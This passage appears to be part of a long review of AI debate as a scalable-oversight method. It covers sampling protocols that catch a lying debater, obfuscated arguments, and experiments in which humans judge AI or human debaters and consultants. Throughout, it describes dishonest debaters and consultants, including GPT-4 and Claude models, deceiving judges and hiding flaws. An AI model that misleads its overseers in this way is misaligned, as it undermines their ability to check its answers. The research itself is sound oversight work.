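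If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a single mistake is enough to overturn her conclusion. Bob's chance of finding it is 1 in 50, so ρ is 50. The table gives ρ for several versions of her claim:

| Papers that Alice says qualify | False ones needed to overturn the claim | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
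| 55 of 99 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Some subclaims matter more than others, so Bob shouldn't always pick them with equal probability. He finds the right probabilities by solving a linear program, an optimization problem whose goal and constraints are simple sums. He gives each subclaim i a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more. The weights in any set of subclaims must add up to at least 1 if wrong answers from Alice to all of them would overturn the claim. Bob minimizes the total weight subject to this constraint, and this minimum is ρ. He then picks each subclaim with probability t<sub>i</sub>/ρ.

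For instance, suppose a conclusion holds if a dataset is genuine and at least two of three replications succeeded. Alice says that all four subclaims are true. A fake dataset would overturn the conclusion on its own, so the dataset gets a weight of 1. Any two failed replications would also overturn it, so each replication gets a weight of 1/2. The weights add up to 2.5, so Bob, who checks one subclaim, picks the dataset with probability 1/2.5, or 40%, and each replication with probability 20%. He then has at least a 40% chance of catching Alice if her conclusion is wrong. If he picked each subclaim with equal probability, he would miss a fake dataset three times out of four.

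The same number also measures how well Alice can hide. She can choose at random among the sets of lies that would overturn the claim, so that no subclaim is false more than 1/ρ of the time. In the example, she would fake the dataset 40% of the time and a random pair of replications 60% of the time. Each of the four subclaims would then be false 40% of the time, so Bob could not catch her more often than that, whatever he chose. Linear programming duality is the general result that Alice's best hiding and Bob's best searching lead to the same number.

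The single-adviser protocol by Chen and colleagues requires the conclusion to hold even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that within a single split, this condition is the special case of low ρ in which all the weights are equal. The two protocols otherwise cover different situations, because the one by Chen and colleagues needs a complete description of the computation at the start, while Alice can work out her decomposition as the debate proceeds.

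The full protocol sets a limit on ρ and goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. If her answers don't imply the claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob solves the linear program. If ρ is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
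5. After d levels, the judge checks the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer is correct.

If Alice's answer at one level is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to a wrong answer at the next. Over d levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, which is 1 in 1,024 if ρ is 4 and there are five levels. At that rate, the debaters would have to repeat the debate about 4,700 times for Bob to have a 99% chance of catching her at least once. The number of repetitions needed is proportional to ρ<sup>d</sup>, multiplied by log n if the chance of missing a lie has to shrink as questions get longer.

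That is a lot of debates, but with 99 subclaims in each split, the whole tree would have about 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom. An honest Alice has to answer only 99 at each of the five levels, or 495 in each debate. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree.

For a majority vote, Bob can find his weights with a single division. For more complicated rules, the linear program could have an enormous number of constraints, one for each set of lies that would overturn the claim. The rule therefore has to be simple enough for Bob to analyze.

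An honest Alice can also lose with a correct answer if her evidence is finely balanced. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers qualify, the assumption is justified, but she can't defend it by this route when the limit on ρ is 4. She can't defend the opposite answer either, because a single mistake would overturn that too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends the limit on ρ as a natural restriction, on the grounds that people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and fails if any one of them changes.

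### Chains gain nothing

Many arguments are sensitive by nature. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps, all of which must be correct. Alice splits it in half, then splits each half in half, and so on for ten levels. At each split, an error in either half invalidates the claim, so both halves need a weight of 1 and ρ is 2. Bob's chance of reaching a single false step is 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, the same as if he chose a step at random.

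Other ways of splitting the proof don't help. If Alice divides it into 32 parts and each part into 32 steps, ρ is 32 and there are two levels, so ρ<sup>d</sup> is again 1,024. For a chain, ρ<sup>d</sup> always equals the number of steps. In the original game, ten rounds were enough because Bob knew which half contained the mistake.

Arguing that a chain is broken is much easier. If Alice says that the proof fails because step 700 is wrong, her whole case depends on the half of the proof that contains step 700, then on the quarter that contains it, and so on down to the step itself. At every level, Bob gives all the weight to the part containing step 700, ρ is 1, and the judge checks that step.

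Beth Barnes raised the problem of chains in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the formal work but didn't think prover-estimator debate solved the original examples of obfuscated arguments. The definition of stability at the time excluded any argument where errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct.

Part of this disagreement is about what kind of problem obfuscation is. Brown-Cohen and Irving emphasize that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing even if her argument is unstable. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also means ignoring many honest ones.

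Brown-Cohen and Irving also proved that a stable version of an argument exists if each of its basic claims has enough independent evidence. Their method takes a majority vote on each claim, an idea John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the proof relied on the 2025 definition of stability, which left out errors that occur together. If such errors are possible, extra evidence doesn't make a chain of steps stable. Suppose that each of 100 steps has 99 pieces of evidence, all of which Alice says are sound. Fifty false pieces about the same step are enough to overturn the conclusion. Bob has to spread his weights over all 9,900 pieces, and the sensitivity of the whole argument is 198, compared with 100 for the chain alone. The judge would also have to know whether the pieces of evidence were independent, which Brown-Cohen and Irving left as an open question.

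It is unclear how often honest debaters would have to rely on sensitive arguments. Barnes suggested that obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct in practice. She also thought that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find things that a model knows and can't defend with a short, stable argument. For example, a model may have learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. Irving agreed that the question needs experiments, and thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

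### Two kinds of equilibrium

The two protocols handle the same class of problems but differ in what they require of Bob and in what they guarantee:

| | Prover-estimator debate | The October 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob has to know | How likely each subclaim is to be true | How the claim depends on its subclaims |
| Kind of equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice committing first | Dominant strategy |
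| What the guarantee covers | Questions on average | Every question |
| Main cost | Bob's estimates, whose cost grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split | Repetitions, whose number grows with ρ<sup>d</sup> |

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best reply depends on Alice's strategy, possibly in a complicated way. If Alice finds a new way to lie, Bob's estimates may no longer protect him, and he has to learn new ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore recommend training methods that aim specifically for the Stackelberg equilibrium, which in practice means updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

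In the 2026 protocol, an honest Alice with a suitable decomposition wins every debate, so no other strategy can do better against any opponent. Bob's sampling rule also works against every Alice. If he knew where the lie was, he could do better in a single debate by going straight to it, but with enough repetitions the rule already catches a lying Alice almost every time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that a dominant strategy is much easier to reach in training than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

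Honesty's advantage over lying can still be small. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, an honest Alice wins every debate, but a dishonest one may win 1,023 out of 1,024. Training on single debates would rarely reveal the difference.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, for prover-estimator debate. The debates were about questions on long passages, and larger language models replaced the human judge. They updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and the prover barely changed. In a transcript they published, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

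Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn an equilibrium that exists on paper, but they don't think their results refute the theory. The experiment is weak evidence for or against it. A model that can't split a claim into relevant parts can't play the game, however good the incentives are. The estimator also learned from the correct answers to the subclaims rather than from the zero-sum score, and no test included a deliberately hidden flaw.

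### Why a better protocol would need a different kind of judge

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better on the same decomposition without using more information about human judgment. Its lower bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see the entire tree of subclaims and talk to Alice freely. The checker can learn whether a subclaim at the bottom is true only by sending it to the human-judgment oracle. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a reliable checker needs a number of queries proportional to ρ<sup>d</sup>.

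Suppose the checker makes 100 queries about the proof of 1,024 steps. When all the steps are correct, at least one of them has less than a 10% chance of being among the 100. If that step were false and the rest were true, the checker would usually see the same answers as before and accept the proof. The theorem extends this reasoning to every kind of decomposition, using sets of lies in place of the single false step. A checker needs at least 0.98ρ<sup>d</sup> queries to be right 99% of the time whether or not the claim is true. When ρ<sup>d</sup> is 1,024, that is 1,004 queries, compared with about 4,700 repetitions of the protocol.

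The bound counts the judge's queries together with Bob's, which are only predictions of human answers. It therefore limits the total checking, but a protocol could still shift most of that work from people to Bob, as doubly-efficient debate does. The bound also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If every step of a chain depended on the same human judgment, one query would settle them all.

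The most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box. Single-adviser proofs for PSPACE avoid this kind of assumption, but doing the same here would require someone to "read the code" behind human judgment, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers implausible. The paper leaves open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would be enough.

Chen and colleagues show how much such an assumption could help. They consider an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula with only small powers of its variables. A lie about one answer then shows up nearly everywhere, so their protocol needs only one query to the oracle, even if the conclusion depends on every answer. Any database can be extended to an oracle of this form, but nobody has such a formula for human judgment. Chen and colleagues hope to move on to oracles that a simple machine learning model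 could learn.

The same trick could also make arguments look more stable than they are. Irving pointed out that rewriting a problem as polynomials can always produce a large amount of independent evidence for a claim. To prevent this, prover-estimator debate requires Alice to know the correct answer to every subclaim, and she could not answer most of the questions that such a rewriting creates.

A protocol could also make better use of what Bob knows. The checker in the lower bound has no information about a step until it queries the oracle, but a mathematician can often tell that a lemma is wrong without checking every line of its proof. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw. Nobody has found one yet, but it would let judges trust some long and sensitive arguments while still rejecting obfuscated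 ones.

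## Do people judge more accurately after hearing a debate?

The 2023, 2025 and 2026 protocols treat human judgment as a black box that answers questions. It takes experiments to find out whether real people, with limited time and patience, reach the right answer after listening to two opponents.

An experimenter needs questions that the judge can't answer alone but whose answers the experimenter knows. The usual method is to let the debaters read a short story that the judge can't see, and ask the judge a multiple-choice question about it. The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Most experiments use its science fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long. General knowledge is of little help because the stories are invented. The researchers keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each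 debater.

Debaters can quote the story, and software marks a quotation as genuine if it matches the text. These quotations are the only hard evidence the judge sees, because anything else a debater writes may be a mistake or a lie.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* from a story in which a machine is carrying a group of people away on an alien ship. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quote a remark that the machine's masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest side adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The honest side replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters,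 and quotes the machine telling the passengers that its masters only want to question and examine them. A judge who hasn't read the story can read that quotation but can't check whether the story mentions bounty hunters.

### Arguments that added nothing to quotations

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes the same group's first experiment, in which 194 online workers could see the full story, but for only 90 seconds, too little time to read it. Some workers had only the story. Others also had one to three quotations supporting each answer, and a third group had the story, the quotations and a short argument for each answer. Fourteen professional writers picked the quotations and wrote the arguments, and they earned a bonus whenever a worker chose the answer they supported.

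Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments didn't help. In a follow-up survey, workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no such difference. A quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers in this experiment had worked separately, so nobody answered anyone else's claims. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired ten writers to add a rebuttal to each argument. They also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 people in a pilot, and allowed them five minutes per judgment. Judges could decline to answer. Under the first set of incentives, it paid to decline unless they were at least 60% sure, and under the second, unless they were at least 75% sure. After the rebuttals, the results were as follows:

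| Sure enough to answer | What judges had besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either set of incentives. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this, because two people rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, with higher marks for those defending correct answers.

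Both experiments suggest that arguments add nothing to well-chosen quotations. Still, workers in the first experiment who had both quotations and arguments were more accurate than those who had only the story. The second experiment didn't include this comparison, because all its judges saw quotations.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge and let each debate run as long as the judge wanted. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning.

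The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions and had to state how probable each answer was. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice the space.

Judges received hourly pay and competed for places on a leaderboard. A judge who gave the correct answer a final probability of p, after asking for t extra rounds, scored log<sub>2</sub> p − 0.05t. Without extra rounds, a judge scored −1 for giving each answer 50%, −0.15 for giving the correct answer 90%, and −3.32 for giving the wrong answer 90%, so judges had reason not to exaggerate their confidence. Each extra round subtracted 0.05, so a judge who already gave the correct answer 90% gained from another round only if it raised that probability above about 93%.

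The researchers ran 413 sessions between February and August 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants in some sessions, but the judges were always human.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
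| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When people did the arguing, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. Some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

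Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. Debaters wrote more per round, so the reduction in text was closer to a tenth than a third. Quotations revealed 3.5% of the story in an average debate, compared with 5.8% in an average consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to quote more because the judge had no other reason to believe them, whereas a debater's claim gained credibility when the opponent couldn't refute it.

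The average judge scored better than −1 only in human debates. A judge could get −1 by answering 50–50 at the start and leaving. Judges were also overconfident when they felt almost certain. In human debates, those who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues examined every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer, about 25 in each format, and labeled the causes. Many errors had more than one cause.

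Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. No debate failed in quite this way, because the opponent could produce the missing quotation. But in 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater left important evidence unused. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to one of the judge's false intuitions.

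Judges also ended some debates too early. A third of the failed debates ended either after a single round or right after the judge switched sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. A rule requiring one more round in such cases would be easy to add.

Michael and colleagues see these errors as a good sign for debate, because a more skilled honest debater would use more of the evidence, while a more skilled dishonest consultant would hide more of it. But greater skill would also help dishonest debaters, and the researchers admit that their students may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too soon.

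The judges' instructions were to identify the correct answer, not to punish lies, but they usually turned against a debater who was caught in an obvious lie. The argument that debate rewards honesty depends on this behavior, but it didn't always help the debater with the correct answer. In two of the failed debates, that debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. At least one debater arguing for the correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

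The obfuscated arguments that had made the physics debates fail weren't a significant problem here. One likely reason is that a few lines of a story are usually enough to answer a question about it, so a dishonest debater can't hide a flaw among hundreds of steps.

Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Its debates were less informative than human ones, and its consultancies were less misleading. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was text it had already used. Judges also gave it low marks for responding to its opponent. When GPT-4 was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one, perhaps because they found it easier to recognize a clumsy lie than to trust an honest argument.

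### Making AI debaters more persuasive

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters could help human judges after all. The debates used the same hidden stories and had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. In the method that worked best, called best-of-N, the debater writes N versions of its next argument. A second model, which hasn't read the story, predicts which version a judge would find most convincing, and the debater uses that one. In the other method, a model criticizes a draft and the debater rewrites it. Neither method uses the correct answers, so developers could apply both to questions nobody can answer.

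For the main comparison, copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each other and chose each argument from 16 versions. The human judges were 21 people, whom the researchers had selected from 30 after a training period. The table shows judge accuracy for people and for an AI judge:

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

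The AI judge would have been right about 92.5% of the time if it had read the story. Earlier research suggests that people who read the story would be right at least 89% of the time, so debate brought the human judges close to that accuracy.

The human judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When the researchers discarded every verdict in which the judge was less than 75% sure, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, although Michael and colleagues had suggested such questions as one reason their debates worked and the earlier ones didn't.

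Khan and colleagues then tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They held a tournament among 20 AI debaters and rated them using Elo, the chess rating system in which a player rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of the time. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings.

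In self-play, a debater faces an opponent of exactly its own skill, so extra persuasiveness that helps both sides equally cancels out, and only the advantage of being right remains. If a model is rated 200 points higher when it defends correct answers, a judge will pick the correct answer in about 76% of the model's debates with itself. On a fresh set of questions, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. With consultants, judge accuracy fell as ratings rose, because extra persuasiveness helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones.

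These trends are some of the best evidence that training debaters to win will also make debates more truthful, but the judges in these tests were AI models. Human judges saw debaters of only one skill level, so the experiment can't show whether people also become more accurate as AI debaters improve. The only hint comes from the earlier experiment, where replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised human judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy.

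### Why the results with AI debaters differ

People who judged AI consultants were about equally accurate in the two studies, at 80% and 78%. The studies differed in how accurately people judged debates, at 78% with GPT-4 and 88% with GPT-4-Turbo.

Much of this probably comes from better debating. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, refined their prompts by testing which ones won more debates, and kept only the most promising of 16 arguments. Their strongest debaters relied on long, genuine quotations, which GPT-4 had failed to supply. Julian Michael, who led the earlier study, told Quanta Magazine that the models had become good enough at debating for results to start showing.

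The judges differed too. Those in the later study had practiced for weeks, and the researchers had dropped the weaker ones, so we can't credit the debaters with the whole ten points. Even with the improved debaters, human judges who chose wrongly did so most often because the correct answer was argued weakly, usually with badly chosen quotations. Debates between people also failed most often for this reason.

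### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Both positive results depend partly on how badly judges do in consultancy, where half the time they hear only the argument for the wrong answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery object that hearing both sides is bound to be better than this, and conclude that debate's advantage over consultancy shows little about how it compares with other methods.

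Consultancy did especially badly with the AI judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael pointed out that this judge had sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. When half the consultants are defending a wrong answer, a judge that agrees this often can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it only ever rejects wrong answers. The human judges' 78% accuracy with consultancy is therefore a much harder baseline for debate to beat than the AI judge's 54%.

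In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued for a stronger baseline, in which a consultant chooses which answer to defend and is rewarded for convincing the judge. Suppose the best argument for the correct answer would convince the judge 80% of the time, and the best argument for the wrong answer 60% of the time. If a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, the judge is right 60% of the time. But a consultant that maximizes its chance of convincing the judge will always choose the correct answer, so users who adopt its choice will be right every time. If the two percentages were swapped, it would always choose the wrong answer.

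Roger thought there was a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments, disagreed in a reply to Roger's post. He argued that a judge who hears only one side has little hope of telling truth from falsehood, since he could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational and also that it is irrational. In a debate, he said, the judge can compare the two arguments and see how each side answers the other.

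Open consultancy has its own weakness as a baseline for experiments with current models. Most of these models choose the correct answer when they know it, so a judge who believes everything they say will score well without doing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. They propose instead measuring how much more reward an adviser earns by defending the truth than by defending a falsehood.

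This measure can be roughly estimated for the human sessions run by Michael and colleagues. Dishonest consultants convinced the judge 40% of the time. For overall accuracy to be 74%, honest consultants must have succeeded about 88% of the time, an advantage of 48 percentage points. In debates, the honest side won 84% of the time and the dishonest side 16%, an advantage of 68 points. So even consultancy rewarded honesty on average, as Roger would expect, and debate rewarded it more. These averages combine questions that differ, though, and a consultant free to choose would lie on the questions where the judge was easier to deceive.

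In practice, people usually consult an AI system that is right most of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. All could chat with GPT-3.5, which answered 75% of the questions correctly, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. The people who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

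Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, which is when supervision matters most, but participants who read them gave slightly less accurate probabilities overall. The arguments also didn't respond to each other, so this wasn't a full debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares full debates with "double consultancy", a similar format in which the judge hears two consultants who ignore each other. Debate did better, but the judge was an AI model.

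### How much of the work do quotations do?

A judge who has seen none of a story will learn something from any genuine quotation. So part of the rise from 60% to 88% must come from seeing pieces of the text, regardless of who picked them or what the debaters said about them.

To separate the effects of quotations and arguments, Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. Their AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a dishonest debater could invent events freely. It was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding arguments lowered its accuracy because the dishonest debater could use them to explain away the evidence. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because debates with both were more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

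They didn't repeat this comparison with human judges, but its result matches Parrish and colleagues' 2022 finding that quotations helped people and arguments didn't. Fact-checking gives similar results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to check sentences written by one of Google's Gemini models, with help from an AI assistant that searched the web. When the assistant showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quoted evidence, it helped people in the cases it had judged correctly without misleading them in the others. This benefit disappeared as the checkers gained practice.

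The second debater is still necessary, because someone has to find the few lines out of 5,000 words that matter, and a dishonest consultant won't volunteer them. Competition gives each side a reason to look for evidence the other would prefer to leave out. In this respect, the story debates resemble the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, where debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them. Both support the claim that opponents with conflicting interests will bring out decisive evidence when it exists and the judge can recognize it. They provide much less evidence about whether the judge can follow a long chain of reasoning, or whether an honest debater can explain what is wrong with one.

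Khan and colleagues accept this limit. They expect useful debates to rest on evidence that the judge can verify, such as data, trusted sources or the output of a simulator. Some of what a model has learned, such as the kind of trained intuition that Michael and colleagues mention, may have no such evidence to support it.

### From hidden stories to superior reasoning

The samples are small. Given the results from Michael and colleagues, the true gap between human debate and consultancy could be anywhere from about zero to 20 percentage points. Their sessions also weren't fully independent, because the same people judged many debates and some questions came from the same story. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, after months of debates, so the two formats had partly different participants. Their partial checks for such effects supported the main result. Khan and colleagues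 collected 953 human verdicts in their final test, but on only 47 questions, and a different 47 might have given noticeably different percentages.

The judges weren't typical either. Most of those in the first study were competitive debaters, and even their skill varied widely. The two best were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. A company that needed thousands of verdicts to train an AI would have to hire less skilled judges or find out how to teach the skill.

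Hiding a story from judges may not be a good stand-in for the gap between people and a more capable AI. The judges in these experiments understood the information they were shown, and could have answered the questions themselves with the story and half an hour. A supervisor of a highly capable system may have all the evidence and still not understand what it implies. The physics debates at OpenAI were closer to that situation, and dishonest debaters in them kept finding new ways to confuse the judge.

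In a 2024 comparison, Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges answered more accurately after a debate than without help when only the debaters could see the text. Results were mixed on tasks where the judges had the same information as the debaters.

The debaters in both positive studies are now several model generations old. Stronger models should make fewer of the mistakes that made the honest side lose debates, but they might also lie far better than GPT-4 did. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used the hidden stories again, but with AI judges. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human judges and a recent model.

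The closest newer study is by Carro and colleagues, who in 2026 had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments before human judges. The debaters' advantage was the model's own knowledge rather than access to a hidden text. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve it. This is better evidence about a real gap in knowledge than any of the story experiments, though 57.6% is well below the 88% from the science fiction debates. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because about half of the judges in the newer study started with a false belief about the subject, while readers of the science fiction debates had no prior opinion. Some of the people who judged claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also started with false beliefs.

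## Does debate correct judges who start with a false belief?

On many real questions, the judge has an opinion before the debate begins, unlike readers of a science fiction story. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that if one debater opened with a false statement the judge already believed, nothing the other said would change the judge's mind. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than whether it follows from the premises.

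The short format of a debate can make a judge's false belief harder to correct. Suppose Bob's case relies on a clinical trial that the judge distrusts. Both debaters know the trial was sound, so Alice attacks a different step, and the debate never addresses the judge's doubt. Debaters trained to win would probably also learn to influence the judge's biases. That would help if biases are easier to weaken than to strengthen, and do harm otherwise.

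Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies. Developers could take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to people who judge well, or train people to judge better. They could change the judges' instructions, since people score higher on some science tests when asked what is known rather than what they believe. They could also find out which questions people judge badly and not rely on debate for those. Two later studies tested how serious the problem is.

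### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical ones.

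Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence level. The judge then spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The models could cite web pages, including misleading ones, and the judges had no access to the sources. Each format had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
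| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and skeptics both became about seven points more accurate after a debate. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For skeptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the groups comes mostly from consultancy. When a consultant argued for a falsehood, judges who had been right gave up their answer about 60% of the time if they were mainstream and 39% if they were skeptics.

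Skeptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before the debate, so a judge's general views are a poor guide to whether that judge was wrong about a particular claim. The judge's first answer is a better guide. The published figures imply that about 45% of judges whose first answer was wrong switched to the right answer after a debate, and about 46% after a consultancy. Debate did better overall because only 15% of judges who were already right switched to the wrong answer, compared with 31% in consultancy.

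Strongly held mistakes were harder to correct. Judges who were wrong but no more than 40% confident switched after 62% of debates, while those who were at least 70% confident switched after 33%. Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy.

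But the selection of judges favors debate in the comparison between the formats. After the consultancies, the researchers chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges knew little more about the claims at the start, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Judges' improvement from before to after each debate doesn't depend on that comparison.

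### Little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people tend to have weaker opinions, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each of their 507 participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, each of which fit one of the general ones. In the aircraft example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and gave up.

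Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The dishonest debater also had to defend the false general belief. In the aircraft debate, it argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist, while the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976.

Some participants judged a debate and others questioned a single consultant. A third group read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject, which tested whether the correction would carry over. Two more groups discussed the debate before giving a final answer, either with other people or with two AI models. The table shows the results for the first three groups:

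| Format | General belief | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Debate, then a different question | True | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Debate, then a different question | False | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% |

Debate raised the accuracy of judges with a false general belief by 24 points, but they were still wrong more often than right. The groups were small, and only the overall improvement for debate was statistically reliable. The results for the different question suggest that some of the correction carried over, but they could be due to chance. Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell slightly.

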